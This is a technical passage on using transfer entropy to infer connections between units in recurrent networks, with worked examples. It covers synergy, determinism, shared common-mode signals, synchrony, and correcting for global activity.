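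The hardest condition to check is that influences don't cancel. Suppose A and B each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, and the target's next state is A − 2B plus noise. The covariance between A and the target is 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0. If everything is Gaussian, the pairwise transfer entropy from A is zero even though its weight is 1. Conditioning on B reveals the link, so cancellation mainly affects pairwise estimates and searches that add one source at a time.

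### Indirect links

The false link that a pairwise estimate adds to a chain from A to B to C can be strong. Let A be a fair coin, tossed afresh at each step, and let B copy A and C copy B, each one step later and with 90% reliability. Each real link has a transfer entropy of 0.53 bits, as in the earlier worked example. C matches the value A had two steps before with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so with two steps of source history

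TE(A→C) = 1 − H(0.18) = 1 − 0.68 = 0.32 bits

This is well over half the value of a real link, so a threshold is unlikely to remove it, but conditioning on B reduces it to zero.

With a single step of source history, the link from A to C would not appear, because A's latest toss has not yet reached C. This holds only if A's value at each step is independent of its earlier values. If A tends to keep its value from one step to the next, as units in recurrent networks often do, its latest value also gives information about the earlier one, and the link can appear.

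The arrow from A to C is correct in an influence graph over two steps, but wrong in the wiring graph or in an influence graph over one step.

Indirect links become more common when activity dies away slowly. In simulations of random linear networks, Sun and colleagues found that pairwise transfer entropy produced more false links as the network approached the point where activity no longer fades. Their own method, the optimal causation entropy described earlier, produced almost none.

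### How the surrounding network changes a link's value

A pairwise estimate depends on more than the connection between the two units. Novelli, Atay and colleagues (2019), in *Deriving pairwise transfer entropy from network structure and motifs*, worked out this dependence for linear networks with independent Gaussian noise of variance 1 in every unit. For weak weights, the main terms of their result are

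TE(X→Y) ≈ ½ w² ( 1 − ½ w² + a − b ) nats

Here w is the weight from X to Y, a is the sum of the squared weights into X from every unit except Y (including X itself), and b is the sum of the squared weights into Y from units other than X and Y. Strong inputs to X make it vary more, so it has more information to pass on. Other inputs to Y act as noise that hides the effect of X.

For a weight of 0.1, the first term is 0.005 nats, or 0.007 bits. The other terms can matter a lot. In simulated networks of 100 units where every link had a weight of 0.1, the average transfer entropy of a link varied by a factor of three with the number of connections into its source and target. It was highest for links from hubs to units with few connections, and lowest for links in the opposite direction. A single threshold for the whole graph therefore tends to drop links into hubs, so the hubs appear to receive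 fewer connections than they do.

The full formula also contains terms for motifs, which are small patterns of connections. Positive weights raise the transfer entropy if X and Y share a parent as well as a direct link, or if a second path leads from X to Y. Links within a tightly connected group are therefore easier to find than links between groups. A shared parent without a direct link has an effect only at the sixth power of the weights. With weights of 0.15, the sixth power is about 2,000 times smaller than the square, so such false links are negligible in a weakly coupled network but become important as the weights grow.

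It is less clear how far these results carry over to non-linear networks. Novelli and colleagues repeated their simulations on networks whose units follow random logic rules. Incoming connections had a similar effect, but tight grouping had the opposite effect.

Loops also affect transfer entropy, and recurrent networks contain many of them. In *Directed Cycles as Higher-Order Units of Information Processing in Complex Networks*, Rajpal, Expert and Vasiliauskaitė (2025) planted small motifs in 1,000 random linear networks. Peak transfer entropy was higher in motifs where activity took parallel routes in one direction than in motifs where it looped back to its starting point.

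### What logic gates reveal

Missed links are easiest to see in logic gates, because every probability is known exactly. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami calculated transfer entropy for all 16 gates with two inputs, X and Y, each independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. The table shows three of these gates and an example from Sun and colleagues that uses ordinary addition. The last column gives the transfer entropy from one input when the other is known.

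| Rule for the output | Output entropy (bits) | From one input alone | With the other input known |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPY: same as X | 1.00 | 1.00 from X, 0 from Y | 1.00 from X, 0 from Y |
| AND: 1 only if both inputs are 1 | 0.81 | 0.31 from each | 0.50 from each |
| XOR: 1 if the inputs differ | 1.00 | 0 from each | 1.00 from each |
| Addition: X + Y | 1.50 | 0.50 from each | 1.00 from each |

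COPY is the case described earlier, which transfer entropy gets right.

For AND, the output is 1 a quarter of the time, so its entropy is 0.81 bits. If X is 0, the output is 0. If X is 1, the output equals Y, which has one bit of uncertainty. Knowing X therefore leaves half a bit of uncertainty on average, and the transfer entropy from X is 0.81 − 0.50 = 0.31 bits. The transfer entropy from Y is the same. The two inputs together determine the output completely, but their separate transfer entropies add up to only 0.62 bits, which is 0.19 bits less than the output's entropy.

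For XOR, transfer entropy from the individual inputs accounts for none of the output's entropy. If X is 1, the output is the opposite of Y and is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. Knowing only one input doesn't help predict the output, although flipping either one always flips it. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami compare this to the one-time pad, a cipher in which neither the key nor the coded text alone reveals anything about the message.

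Of the 16 two-input logic gates, 8 behave like AND and 2 like XOR. The other 6 depend on at most one input, and for these, pairwise transfer entropy matches influence exactly.

The missing information is *synergy*, which two sources give only together. *Redundancy* is information that either source gives on its own. If the two inputs of a COPY gate were always equal, each would have a transfer entropy of 1 bit when measured alone and 0 bits when conditioned on the other.

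*Partial information decomposition* splits what two sources jointly reveal about a target into four parts: redundancy R, synergy S, and the unique information U₁ and U₂ that only one of the sources provides. The parts are related to the quantities in the table:

- Information from source 1 alone = R + U₁
- Information from source 1 with source 2 known = U₁ + S

Conditioning therefore removes redundancy and adds synergy. This is why conditional transfer entropy can be either smaller or larger than the pairwise value.

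These equations don't determine the four parts. For AND, they show only that synergy exceeds redundancy by 0.19 bits. One common convention sets redundancy to the smaller of the two single-source values, which gives R = 0.31, S = 0.50 and no unique information. If we instead require independent inputs to have no redundancy, S = 0.19 and each input has 0.31 bits of unique information. Researchers disagree about which definition is right.

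Addition has synergy too, even though each input contributes separately to the sum. Recurrent units add up their inputs, so some synergy is normal in these networks and does not mean that they compute anything like XOR. A single tanh unit cannot compute XOR, because raising one of its inputs always pushes the output in the same direction. If its sources are independent, each has a positive pairwise transfer entropy to the unit.

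Gated units are closer to XOR. A source that acts only through the gate of a GRU controls how far the target moves, while other units control the direction. If upward and downward movements are equally common, knowing this source doesn't change the average prediction, and the Gaussian formula can miss the link completely. A non-linear estimator can still find it, because the source changes how much the target varies.

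### The critique by James, Barnett and Crutchfield

James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015) used XOR in *Information Flows?* to argue that transfer entropy does not measure information flow, by which they mean information in the target that comes only from the source's past.

"Information Flows? A Critique of Transfer Entropies" gives an example in which Y's next state is the XOR of the current states of X and Y. The transfer entropy from X to Y is 1 bit, but the paper argues that it is wrong to credit this bit to X alone, as if it moved from X to Y at every step. Y's next state can be predicted from the pasts of X and Y together, but either past on its own gives no information about it.

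In another example, X and Y determine a third series, Z, by XOR. The pairwise transfer entropy from each source to Z is zero, which understates the influence. The conditional transfer entropy is 1 bit from each source, which overstates the flow because Z has only 1 bit in total. The paper concludes that graphs with arrows between pairs are the wrong model for such systems, and suggests hypergraphs, in which a single link can join several sources to a target.

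The critique is right that transfer entropy doesn't measure an amount of information that moved from one unit to another, and that the values on different arrows can't be summed. Its case against the arrows themselves is weaker. When Y's next state is the XOR of X and Y, flipping X flips that next state, so the arrow from X to Y belongs in the influence graph. In the three-series example, the pairwise graph is wrong, but conditional transfer entropy finds both real links, as James and colleagues acknowledge.

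Tehrani-Saleh and Adami trace the problem to Shannon's mutual information, which relates only two variables at a time, rather than to Schreiber's formula. They warn that calculations with more variables need much more data and perhaps exponentially more computation.

XOR is the hardest case, because a search that adds one source at a time gets a value of zero for each input and stops. Finding the inputs requires testing sources in pairs. A network of 100 units has 4,851 possible pairs of sources for each target, or 485,100 in total, and a network of 1,000 units has nearly 500 million. Where no such combinations exist, the stepwise search needs little data. In the linear simulations of Sun and colleagues, missed links became rare after about 300 time steps, and networks of up to 500 units needed no more data than smaller ones with the same density of links.

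Sun and colleagues exclude XOR from their theorem through the third assumption, and regard such cases as rare because exact cancellation requires probabilities of exactly one half. But near-cancellation is almost as bad in practice. If each input is 1 with a probability of 60%, the pairwise transfer entropy from each is 0.028 bits, the same as the average spurious value for eight bins and 10,000 time steps.

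In *A Generative Model for Higher-Order Network Dynamics*, Sánchez, Papamarkou and colleagues (2026) tested measures of joint influence on simulated networks, where the true influences are known. They compared networks in which the product of two units' states drives a third with the same networks without the joint term. Several measures detected the joint influence when it was strong enough, but identifying which units took part became harder as the number of candidates grew. Sánchez and colleagues also caution that ordinary pairwise connections can produce the same statistical signs, as they do in the addition example.

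### Networks that run without noise

A trained recurrent network is usually deterministic, so the same input always produces the same activity, which causes a problem that more data cannot solve.

Transfer entropy can almost vanish even when one unit influences another. Lizier and Prokopenko found an example in a cellular automaton, a row of cells that are each 0 or 1. Every cell updates by the same fixed rule from its own state and those of its two neighbours. Much of the row settles into a background pattern that repeats every four steps. A cell with two states couldn't produce such a long cycle alone, so its neighbours must be influencing it. But when Lizier and Prokopenko included 16 steps of the target cell's history, transfer entropy in the background almost vanished, because each cell's own past predicted its next state. The same would happen in a recurrent network that receives a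 constant input and settles into a repeating cycle.

Transfer entropy can miss influence even when the network's activity is chaotic. According to Takens' theorem, which Butler and colleagues describe, 2d + 1 past values of one variable are generally enough to reconstruct the whole state of a deterministic system with d dimensions. A target's own past then already contains any information a source could add, so every transfer entropy into it is zero. A network whose activity fills 500 dimensions would need 1,001 steps of history for this to happen, but one whose activity is confined to five dimensions would need only 11.

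Transfer entropy can be infinite when the target's history is too short. Bian and Bollt (2025), in *The problem of infinite information flow*, studied continuous systems in which the present states of source and target together determine the target's next state. They proved that transfer entropy is infinite if the target's present state alone leaves a continuous range of possible next states, and zero if it determines the next state. Neither value measures how strong the link is, and the finite values that analysts report for such systems reflect the estimator's resolution.

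Determinism can also suggest a link in the wrong direction. In an example from Butler and colleagues, X follows its own chaotic rule and drives Y, which has no effect on X:

X(t) = 3.9 X(t−1) ( 1 − X(t−1) )

Y(t) = 3.7 Y(t−1) ( 1 − Y(t−1) − 0.2 X(t−1) )

Two successive values of Y determine X(t−1) through the second equation, and the first equation then gives X(t). The authors conclude that a Granger test would report a link from Y to X. This happens only if X is measured or modeled imprecisely, because X's exact last value already determines its next one. With binned data or a poorly fitting model, Y's past serves as a second measurement of X and improves the prediction of X's next value.

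### Adding noise or varying the input

Noise makes the values finite, but they depend on where the noise enters. Bian and Bollt considered a target that multiplies its source by a whole number d and keeps only the fractional part, with uniform noise of amplitude ε on the target. The information between source and target was ln(1/ε) for every d, so it measured only the noise. Sorting both variables into 300 bins worked better. It gave 5.0 nats for d = 2 and 3.4 for d = 10, a reasonable drop because a larger d scrambles the source more. But these values also depend on the number of bins.

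Adding a small amount of independent noise to every unit at every step gives a more useful result. Suppose the noise is Gaussian, with the same small variance everywhere, and the analyst conditions on the input, the network's previous state and the present states of all the other units. The only thing still unknown about source j is its own latest noise. That noise reaches target i multiplied by g = wᵢⱼ (1 − tanh²(s)), where s is the total input to the target, and the target then adds noise of its own. The transfer entropy is the average of

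½ ln( 1 + g² ) nats

The formula no longer contains the noise level, and g is the one-step influence derived earlier from the update rule. For a weight of 0.5, the conditional transfer entropy is 0.16 bits when the target's total input is near zero and less than a hundred-millionth of a bit when it is 5. In this setting, conditional transfer entropy measures the influence graph, including the effect of saturation.

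Adding noise to every unit doesn't require reading the weights, but it is an intervention. It also changes the network's behaviour unless the noise is very small, and very small noise helps only if the recording is precise enough to capture it.

Varying the input unpredictably is less intrusive. It keeps the network out of repeating cycles and prevents a target's past from revealing everything about its sources. But the same input usually reaches many units, so it can also create false links between them. Conditioning on the input removes those links but makes the network deterministic again. A language model that randomly samples its words has the same limitation, because the whole network receives each sampled word as a single input.

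### Information flow defined by interventions

Nihat Ay and Daniel Polani proposed a different measure in 2008, which they called *information flow*. It has nearly the same form as conditional transfer entropy, but the probabilities describe what happens when someone sets the variables instead of merely observing them. In the version that Lizier and Prokopenko give, the flow from A to B with other variables S held fixed is the average of

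log₂ [ p( b | set a, set s ) / Σ p( a′ | set s ) p( b | set a′, set s ) ]

where the sum runs over all values a′ of the source. The numerator is the probability of the target's value b when the source is set to a. The denominator is its average probability over all the values to which the source might be set. If changing the source makes no difference, the two are equal and the flow is zero. To measure direct influence, S must include the target's other direct causes.

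For the logic gates, information flow equals the last column of the table, because independent coin flips already produce every combination of inputs. The two measures differ when the system never produces some combinations by itself. In the earlier example of a source that alternates strictly between 0 and 1, transfer entropy to the noisy copy approaches zero as the history grows, but information flow is still 0.53 bits, because setting the source to the other value would change the copy.

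Lizier and Prokopenko compared the measures on their cellular automaton, for influence from a cell to its right-hand neighbour:

| Measure | Average (bits) |
|---|---|
| Information flow | 0.523 |
| Conditional transfer entropy, 1 step of target history | 0.521 |
| Conditional transfer entropy, 16 steps of target history | 0.193 |
| Pairwise transfer entropy, 16 steps of target history | 0.080 |

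Conditional transfer entropy with one step of history was almost identical to information flow. The target's last state is the only part of its past that directly affects its next one, so a longer history removes real influence. To find causes, Lizier and Prokopenko recommend including only the directly relevant past states, rather than making the history as long as possible, as is usually advised. In a basic recurrent network with its full state recorded, that means one step. They recommend a long history for studying how a system stores and transfers information.

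They also tested for influence from a cell two places away, which is too far to have any effect in one step. Pairwise transfer entropy from that cell was often high because the cell was correlated with the real source. Information flow and conditional transfer entropy were both zero.

Transfer entropy no longer matches influence if the recording lacks important combinations of states. Lizier and Prokopenko borrow an example from philosophy, in which a short circuit causes a fire only when there is flammable material nearby. An observer who never sees a short circuit near flammable material with no other cause of fire present cannot learn from transfer entropy that short circuits cause fires. Similarly, if two units always have the same value, no recording can show which of them drives a third, but an experimenter can hold one fixed, change the other and see whether the third responds.

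## How activity shared across the network creates false links

Units in a recurrent network seldom have exactly the same value at every step, but many of them can rise and fall together. The *common mode* is the part of the activity that all or most units share at the same time. If m(t) is the common mode, the activity of unit i is

hᵢ(t) = m(t) + pᵢ(t)

where pᵢ(t) is the unit's private activity. A common mode can make pairwise transfer entropy positive between units that have no effect on each other.

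### Two sources of common mode

A common mode can come from an external input that reaches many units at once, or the units can generate it among themselves as a collective rhythm or burst. The two often occur together. *The correlation structure of local cortical networks intrinsically results from recurrent dynamics* (2013) splits the fluctuations of a model network into a part that comes from the external input and a part that arises within the network. Replacing the input with a constant removes only the first part.

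No unit can change a shared input, so any arrow that results from it is false, and the analyst should remove it. But altering one unit changes a collective rhythm slightly, and the rhythm then changes the other units, so some of the resulting arrows reflect real influence over several steps. Removing everything that the units share would delete these correct arrows too.

A shared input doesn't always lead to shared activity. In *Input correlations impede suppression of chaos and learning in balanced rate networks*, Engelken, Ingrosso and colleagues (2022) studied simulated networks with strong inhibition. When the input to all units rises, their average activity rises too, which triggers inhibition that cancels most of the increase. In a network of N units, this shrinks the effect on average activity by a factor of about √N, or 71 for their network of 5,000 units. The inhibition did not cancel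 inputs that varied independently from unit to unit. A slow shared input could still get through if it was strong enough to silence the whole network for part of each cycle. A trained network need not have this kind of inhibition, so an analyst can't count on it to prevent false links.

Recordings of ongoing activity often can't show whether correlations come from the network itself or from input its neurons share. Crosser and Brinkman (2025), in *Responses to transient perturbation can distinguish intrinsic from latent criticality*, simulated 15,625 spiking neurons with an input that was correlated across neurons. They could tune both the network and the input close to a tipping point, where fluctuations fade very slowly. Correlations in the ongoing activity faded slowly if either the network or the input was near its tipping point. They then pushed all the neurons up or down at once and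 averaged the response over 400 trials. This response faded slowly only when the network itself was near its tipping point, because averaging removed the influence of the input.

The owner of an artificial network can more simply hold the input constant and see whether the shared activity continues. This test is imperfect because a network may behave differently under a constant input.

### A false link in both directions

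Suppose a shared signal has a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 between successive steps. Units X and Y each equal this signal plus their own private noise, which has a variance of 1 and is drawn independently at each step. The signal and noise are Gaussian, and neither unit affects the other. An artificial network has no noise, but anything that affects only one of the units plays the same role.

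Predicting Y's next value requires estimating the shared signal's present value. Y's present value is a noisy reading of that signal, and an estimate based on it alone has an error variance of 1/2. Adding X's present value, a second noisy reading, reduces the error variance to 1/3.

At the next step, 0.9² = 0.81 of this error variance carries over. The signal's own unpredictable change adds 0.19, and Y's new private noise adds 1. The error variances for Y's next value are therefore

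without X: 0.81 × 1/2 + 0.19 + 1 = 1.595

with X: 0.81 × 1/3 + 0.19 + 1 = 1.46

and the Gaussian formula gives

TE(X→Y) = ½ log₂( 1.595 / 1.46 ) = 0.064 bits

The transfer entropy from Y to X is the same as from X to Y, because the two units are interchangeable. *Validity of time reversal for testing Granger causality* (Winkler, Panknin and colleagues, 2015) describes the same problem in brain recordings, where two noisy sensors that pick up one signal help to predict each other.

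This false link is about nine times as strong as the earlier real link with a weight of 0.1, which had a transfer entropy of 0.007 bits. It is also easily significant, since with 10,000 time steps chance alone exceeds roughly 0.0003 bits only 5% of the time. Shuffling the source does not expose the link as false, because it destroys the shared signal along with any real influence. A longer recording makes the false link more significant. If 100 units all shared the signal in this way, the pairwise graph would contain all 9,900 possible arrows.

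A longer history helps only a little. Even with unlimited history for both units, the transfer entropy is still about 0.04 bits, because past readings of a changing signal cannot fully replace a second current reading.

The false link depends on the signal's memory. If the correlation between successive steps is 0.5 instead of 0.9, the transfer entropy falls to 0.016 bits. If the signal has no memory and reaches both units at once, the transfer entropy is zero, because knowing the signal's present value doesn't help predict its next one.

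Novelli and colleagues found that false links from a shared parent were negligible in weakly coupled networks. In this example, however, the shared signal accounts for half of each unit's variance.

### A false link with a direction

A shared signal with no memory can still create a false link if it reaches the units at different times. Suppose the signal is drawn independently at each step with variance 1, and reaches Y one step before it reaches X. Both units again have private noise of variance 1.

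X's own past contains no information about the value that is about to arrive, so the error variance for X's next value is 2. Y has already received that value. Knowing Y reduces the uncertainty about the signal from 1 to 1/2, so the error variance for X falls to 1.5, and

TE(Y→X) = ½ log₂( 2 / 1.5 ) = 0.21 bits

In the other direction, TE(X→Y) = 0 because Y's next value depends on a signal value that has not yet reached either unit. The result looks exactly like a strong one-way influence from Y to X.

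Chattopadhyay (2014), in *Causality Networks*, gives an example of this kind from Granger and notes that there is no general fix. He adds that in physical systems an unobserved common cause is more likely to produce false links in both directions than in one. This is less reassuring for artificial networks, where delays are exact whole steps. An input might reach Y and a third unit at the same step, and the third unit might pass it to X one step later. The pairwise graph would then include an arrow from Y to X, even though Y has no path to X.

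One proposed safeguard, time reversal, is to compute Granger causality on the original recording and again on the same recording played backwards. A real influence should weaken or change direction in the reversed recording. A shared signal that reaches both units at once gives the same result either way, so the test correctly rejects the two-way link in the first example.

The time-reversal test fails when a shared signal reaches two units at different times. If the signal reaches Y before X, transfer entropy can show a false link from Y to X. Reversing the time series makes the signal reach X first, so the false link changes direction as a real one would and passes the test. Winkler and colleagues simulated pairs of series with a hidden common cause, using 300 runs of 2,000 time steps, and found that time reversal did not rule out the false links.

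If the analyst has recorded the common cause, adding it to the condition removes the false link in both examples. *Towards a robust approach to infer causality in molecular systems* reports a case in which pairwise transfer entropy at long time lags indicated a link between two variables driven by a third, and conditional transfer entropy identified the third as the common driver.

Units can also produce such delays among themselves. In *Causation Entropy Identifies Indirect Influences, Dominance of Neighbors and Anticipatory Couplings*, Sun and Bollt (2015) simulated three chaotic units in which X and Y strongly influenced each other and both influenced Z. Z had no effect on X, directly or indirectly, but the pairwise transfer entropy from Z to X was positive. With such strong coupling, X's next value depends mainly on Y's present value, which depends mainly on X's previous value. Z's present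 value also contains information about that previous value. If the calculation includes only one step of X's history, this information seems to come from Z, and the inferred link runs opposite to the real influence. Including two steps of X's history should remove most of this error.

### Why full synchrony hides real links

If two units have identical traces, the transfer entropy between them is zero. The target's own past already contains everything in the source's past, so the source cannot improve the prediction of the target's next value.

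Sun and Bollt showed the effect with two chaotic units whose coupling strength varied from 0 to 1. When only one unit influenced the other, transfer entropy was positive in the correct direction and zero in reverse for strengths below 0.5. Above 0.5, the units synchronised completely and transfer entropy was zero in both directions. When the units influenced each other equally, they synchronised at strengths between 0.25 and 0.75, where transfer entropy was again zero.

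Sun and Bollt conclude that no measure can detect the coupling once the units are synchronised. This holds for any measure computed only from recorded activity, but an intervention can still reveal the coupling.

Transfer entropy can rise and then fall as coupling grows, so a small value can mean that two units barely interact or that they interact very strongly. In *Causal inference in time series in terms of Rényi transfer entropy* (2022), which uses a generalised form of the measure, the flow from one chaotic oscillator to another increased up to a coupling strength of about 0.12. Full synchrony began at about 0.15, and the difference between the two directions then approached zero. In *Entropic and algebraic transcript-based tools in time series analysis* (2026), the directional measures also peaked under weak synchrony, and under strong synchrony their values were comparable to those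 at small coupling strengths.

False links follow the same pattern. The table repeats the two-way example with different amounts of private noise, and less noise makes the units more alike.

| Variance of private noise | Correlation between the units | False transfer entropy in each direction (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.004 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.064 |
| 0.3 | 0.77 | 0.092 |
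| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.073 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.014 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

The false link is strongest at intermediate levels of private noise, when the two units are similar but not identical. With a lot of noise, the second unit reflects the shared signal too poorly to help predict the target. With very little noise, the target's own value already reflects the signal almost perfectly, so the second unit adds little.

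Transfer entropy also rises and falls in much the same way whether the common mode comes from outside the network or inside it. Paredes, Alvarez-Llamoza and Cosenza (2013), in *Global interactions, information flow, and chaos synchronization*, simulated 10,000 chaotic units that all responded to a shared field. In one version the field followed its own rule, and in the other it was the average of a random 40% of the units. In both versions, transfer entropy from the field to a unit peaked just before full synchrony, at a coupling strength of 0.579, and then dropped to zero. The peak was higher for the external field, so transfer entropy could distinguish the two versions near the onset of synchrony, but not once the units had synchronised.

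### Coupled oscillators in two layers

Seif and Zarei (2026), in *Synchronization, Collective Oscillations, and Information Flow in Duplex Networks*, followed transfer entropy through the onset of synchrony in a larger system. They simulated two layers of 100 oscillators each. Every oscillator influenced all the others in its layer, and also exchanged influence with one partner in the other layer. The phase θᵢ of an oscillator, meaning its position in its cycle, changed at the rate

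ωᵢ + (σ/N) Σⱼ sin( θⱼ − θᵢ ) + λ sin( θ of partner − θᵢ + α )

Here ωᵢ is the oscillator's natural frequency, σ is the coupling within the layer, λ is the coupling between partners, and α shifts the timing of the influence between layers. The natural frequencies were all zero in the first layer and spread evenly over a range of 2.5 in the second.

Seif and Zarei estimated transfer entropy with the KSG method and tested each pair at the 5% level against surrogates that they had shifted in time. With α set to a quarter of a cycle, they mapped the links within the second layer at four coupling strengths:

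| Coupling within the layer (σ) | State of the layer | Transfer entropy between its oscillators |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Incoherent | Near zero |
| 2.30 | Partly synchronised | High, with clear directions |
| 2.50 | Partly synchronised | High, with clear directions |
| 3.50 | Fully synchronised | Near zero |

All the oscillators in a layer influence one another, so this experiment cannot measure false links, though it does show how many real links transfer entropy can miss. The layer's wiring graph has 9,900 arrows at every coupling strength above zero, but the inferred graph is nearly empty at both ends of the coupling range.

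The links between partners are an even clearer case, because their coupling strength λ never changed. Transfer entropy between partners was strong while each layer was incoherent, but negligible once the layers had synchronised.

The apparent drivers also changed with α, although the wiring within the layer stayed the same. With α at zero, synchrony developed gradually at a coupling strength of about 0.8, and the oscillators with the highest natural frequencies (ignoring sign) sent the most information. With α at a quarter of a cycle, synchrony appeared abruptly, and the main senders were the oscillators whose natural frequencies were closest to their partners'. A unit may therefore look like a hub in the inferred graph because of how the network synchronises rather than because of its connections.

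This model also shows why it is hard to separate a collective rhythm from real influence. If r is the strength of the layer's rhythm and ψ is its phase, the coupling within the layer simplifies to

σ r sin( ψ − θᵢ )

Each oscillator responds only to the collective rhythm of its layer, which all the oscillators in the layer create together. Once the analyst knows the rhythm's coherence r and phase ψ, knowing the state of another oscillator in the layer improves the prediction of the first one little or not at all. Conditioning on the rhythm would therefore remove nearly all the real links within the layer from the map.

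### When recurrent networks become synchronous

A recurrent network can develop a common mode without any varying input. *From Chaos to Synchrony in Recurrent Excitatory–Inhibitory Networks with Target-Specific Inhibition* (Martorell, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) works out when this happens in large random networks of tanh units. Half of the units are excitatory, with weights that are positive on average, and half are inhibitory. The weights vary randomly around an average size of J₀/N, and a gain g multiplies them all. The constants β and δ set how strongly the inhibitory units act on the excitatory units and on one another.

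The average activity of the two groups depends on the number

λ = ½ [ 1 − δ + √( (1 + δ)² − 4β ) ]

which is unrelated to the λ in the oscillator model. Starting from silence, shared activity grows when g J₀ times the real part of λ is greater than 1. If λ is a real number, the averages move to a steady non-zero level. If λ is complex, they oscillate. If its real part is negative, no shared activity develops. Martorell and colleagues checked these predictions in simulations with 1,000 units per group:

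| β | δ | λ | Activity that can develop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | A steady shared average, sometimes with chaotic fluctuations around it |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 ± 0.331i | A collective oscillation |
| 1.5 | 1.25 | −0.125 ± 0.484i | Only independent chaotic fluctuations |

In the first two cases, the network can also fluctuate chaotically without a common mode if the random variation in the weights is large compared with their average.

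An oscillation shared across the network can create false links, but a steady average does not, because a constant contains no information about what happens next. Near the point where the oscillation emerges from chaos, Martorell and colleagues found a shared rhythm on top of irregular fluctuations, similar to the signal and private noise in the first example. As the oscillation became stronger, the chaos disappeared and the units became almost perfectly synchronised. A unit's own past then predicts its next value very well, so transfer entropy should miss real links instead.

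The theory is less useful for predicting how a particular trained network will behave. It assumes very large networks with random weights, but training gives the weights structure. Computing λ also requires knowing the weights.

A simple way to check for shared activity without reading the weights is to measure the variance of the network's average activity. If 100 units each have a variance of 2 and fluctuate independently, their average has a variance of 0.02. If half of each unit's variance comes from a shared signal, the variance of the average is 1.01. This check can miss a shared signal that raises some units and lowers others, because the effects cancel in the average.

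### Common mode in an AI model

The most obvious source of common mode in a language model is the input token, the word or piece of a word that the model reads at each step. In the basic recurrent network, every unit receives input from the same token. Because a topic or style lasts for many steps, this shared signal is also correlated from step to step, which can create false links in both directions. One-way false links can appear when the token affects some units directly and others through intermediate units.

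False links can also arise when many units track the same position within a line, a sentence or a repeated format. If this position repeats in a perfectly regular cycle, a long enough target history removes the false links, as in the earlier example of a source that alternates between 0 and 1, but natural text is seldom that regular.

A constant bias added to all units does not create false links, because adding a constant to a trace leaves every transfer entropy unchanged. The bias can still push units towards saturation and so weaken the real influence between them. A shared quantity that changes over time is more of a problem. Many networks rescale all the units of a layer at each step by a factor computed from those units. This factor acts as a common mode, so altering one unit changes all the others slightly.

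The layers in ParaRNN have no recurrent connections between units. In a network with a single such layer and no rescaling, every arrow in the inferred graph would therefore be false, so counting the arrows would directly measure how many false links the shared input creates.

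## What conditioning on global activity removes and what it damages

If a common mode produces false links, an obvious remedy is to hold it known. The common mode itself is rarely on record, so analysts use *global activity*, the average of all N recorded units at one time step:

G(t) = ( h₁(t) + h₂(t) + … + h_N(t) ) / N

Researchers correct for global activity by selecting time steps, adding G to the conditioning set, or subtracting G from each trace. People often call all three "conditioning on global activity", but they can give very different graphs from the same recording.

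### Selecting, conditioning and subtracting

*Selecting* keeps only the time steps at which global activity lies in a chosen range. Stetter, Battaglia and colleagues (2012), in *Model-Free Reconstruction of Excitatory Neuronal Connectivity from Calcium Imaging Signals*, introduced it for laboratory-grown networks of neurons, which they filmed with a dye that glows when a neuron is active. These networks alternate between quiet periods and bursts in which nearly every neuron fires. In a burst, one neuron's activity can set off many others to which it has no direct connection, while in a quiet period a neuron responds mainly to its direct inputs. The team therefore discarded the bursts. With two steps of history, their *generalized transfer entropy* is

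GTE(X→Y) = I( Y(t+1) ; X(t+1), X(t) | Y(t), Y(t−1) ), using only steps where G(t+1) < c

The threshold c separates quiet steps from bursts. Two choices that Stetter and colleagues make in computing the average affect the results. They take it at t+1, the same step as the target value they are trying to predict, and they include all units, even the source and the target.

The formula also includes X(t+1), the source's activity at the same step as the target's new value. A synapse acts within about a millisecond, but a camera frame lasts ten or more, so cause and effect often fall in the same frame. Orlandi, Stetter and colleagues (2013) make this term optional in *Transfer Entropy reconstruction and labeling of neuronal connections from simulated calcium imaging*. Without the term, and with no upper limit on global activity, the formula reduces to ordinary transfer entropy.

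A recurrent layer doesn't need the same-step term, and including it can strengthen false links. In the earlier example, where two units share a signal with a step-to-step correlation of 0.9, it would raise the transfer entropy of the false link from 0.064 to 0.14 bits.

*Conditioning*, in the strict sense, keeps every time step and adds global activity to what the observer already knows:

TE(X→Y | G) = I( Y(t+1) ; X(t) | Y(t), G(t) )

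This is conditional transfer entropy with G as the third variable. The formula uses the average, G, at the source's time step, but an analyst could also use G(t+1), as in the formula for selecting.

*Subtracting* changes the traces before the analysis begins. The simplest version replaces each hᵢ(t) with hᵢ(t) − G(t). Regression allows the units to follow the average to different degrees:

residual of unit i = hᵢ(t) − βᵢ G(t), where βᵢ = cov(hᵢ, G) / var(G)

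The analyst then computes ordinary transfer entropy between the residuals. *The subcortical brain regions influence the cortical areas during resting-state* applies this kind of regression to 114 components of brain activity before estimating influence between them, because the global signal might otherwise be mistaken for a cause.

### Where the remedy works

Return to the two units that share a signal with a correlation of 0.9, and suppose that 98 other units receive the same signal, each with its own private noise of variance 1. Averaging the 98 units leaves the signal intact but reduces the variance of the noise to 1/98. An observer who knows this average and Y's present value can estimate the signal with an error variance of 1/100. Adding X reduces that only to 1/101. The error variances for Y's next value are

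without X: 0.81 × 1/100 + 0.19 + 1 = 1.19810

with X: 0.81 × 1/101 + 0.19 + 1 = 1.19802

The false link falls from 0.064 to about 0.00005 bits. With 10,000 time steps, a significance test would rarely notice what remains.

Subtracting the global activity works even better here. All the units carry the signal equally, so subtraction leaves only private noise. This noise has no memory, so the transfer entropy between the residuals is zero.

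Selecting time steps by global activity is weaker, because the shared signal still varies among the steps that remain. If the analyst keeps the half of the recording in which G(t) is below its mean, 36% of the signal's variance survives, and the Gaussian formula still gives a false link of 0.024 bits. A narrower range would remove more of the variance but leave less data. A band one tenth of a standard deviation wide around the mean keeps about 4% of the steps, or 400 out of 10,000. Selecting makes more sense when the network switches between distinct states, as neuronal cultures do, than when global activity varies smoothly.

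None of the three works well when delays are unequal. In the earlier example, a signal with no memory reached Y one step before X and produced a false link of 0.21 bits from Y to X. Suppose half of the 100 units, including Y, receive each signal value one step before the other half, which includes X. The average then weights the newest and previous signal values equally, and conditioning on it still leaves a false link of about 0.05 bits.

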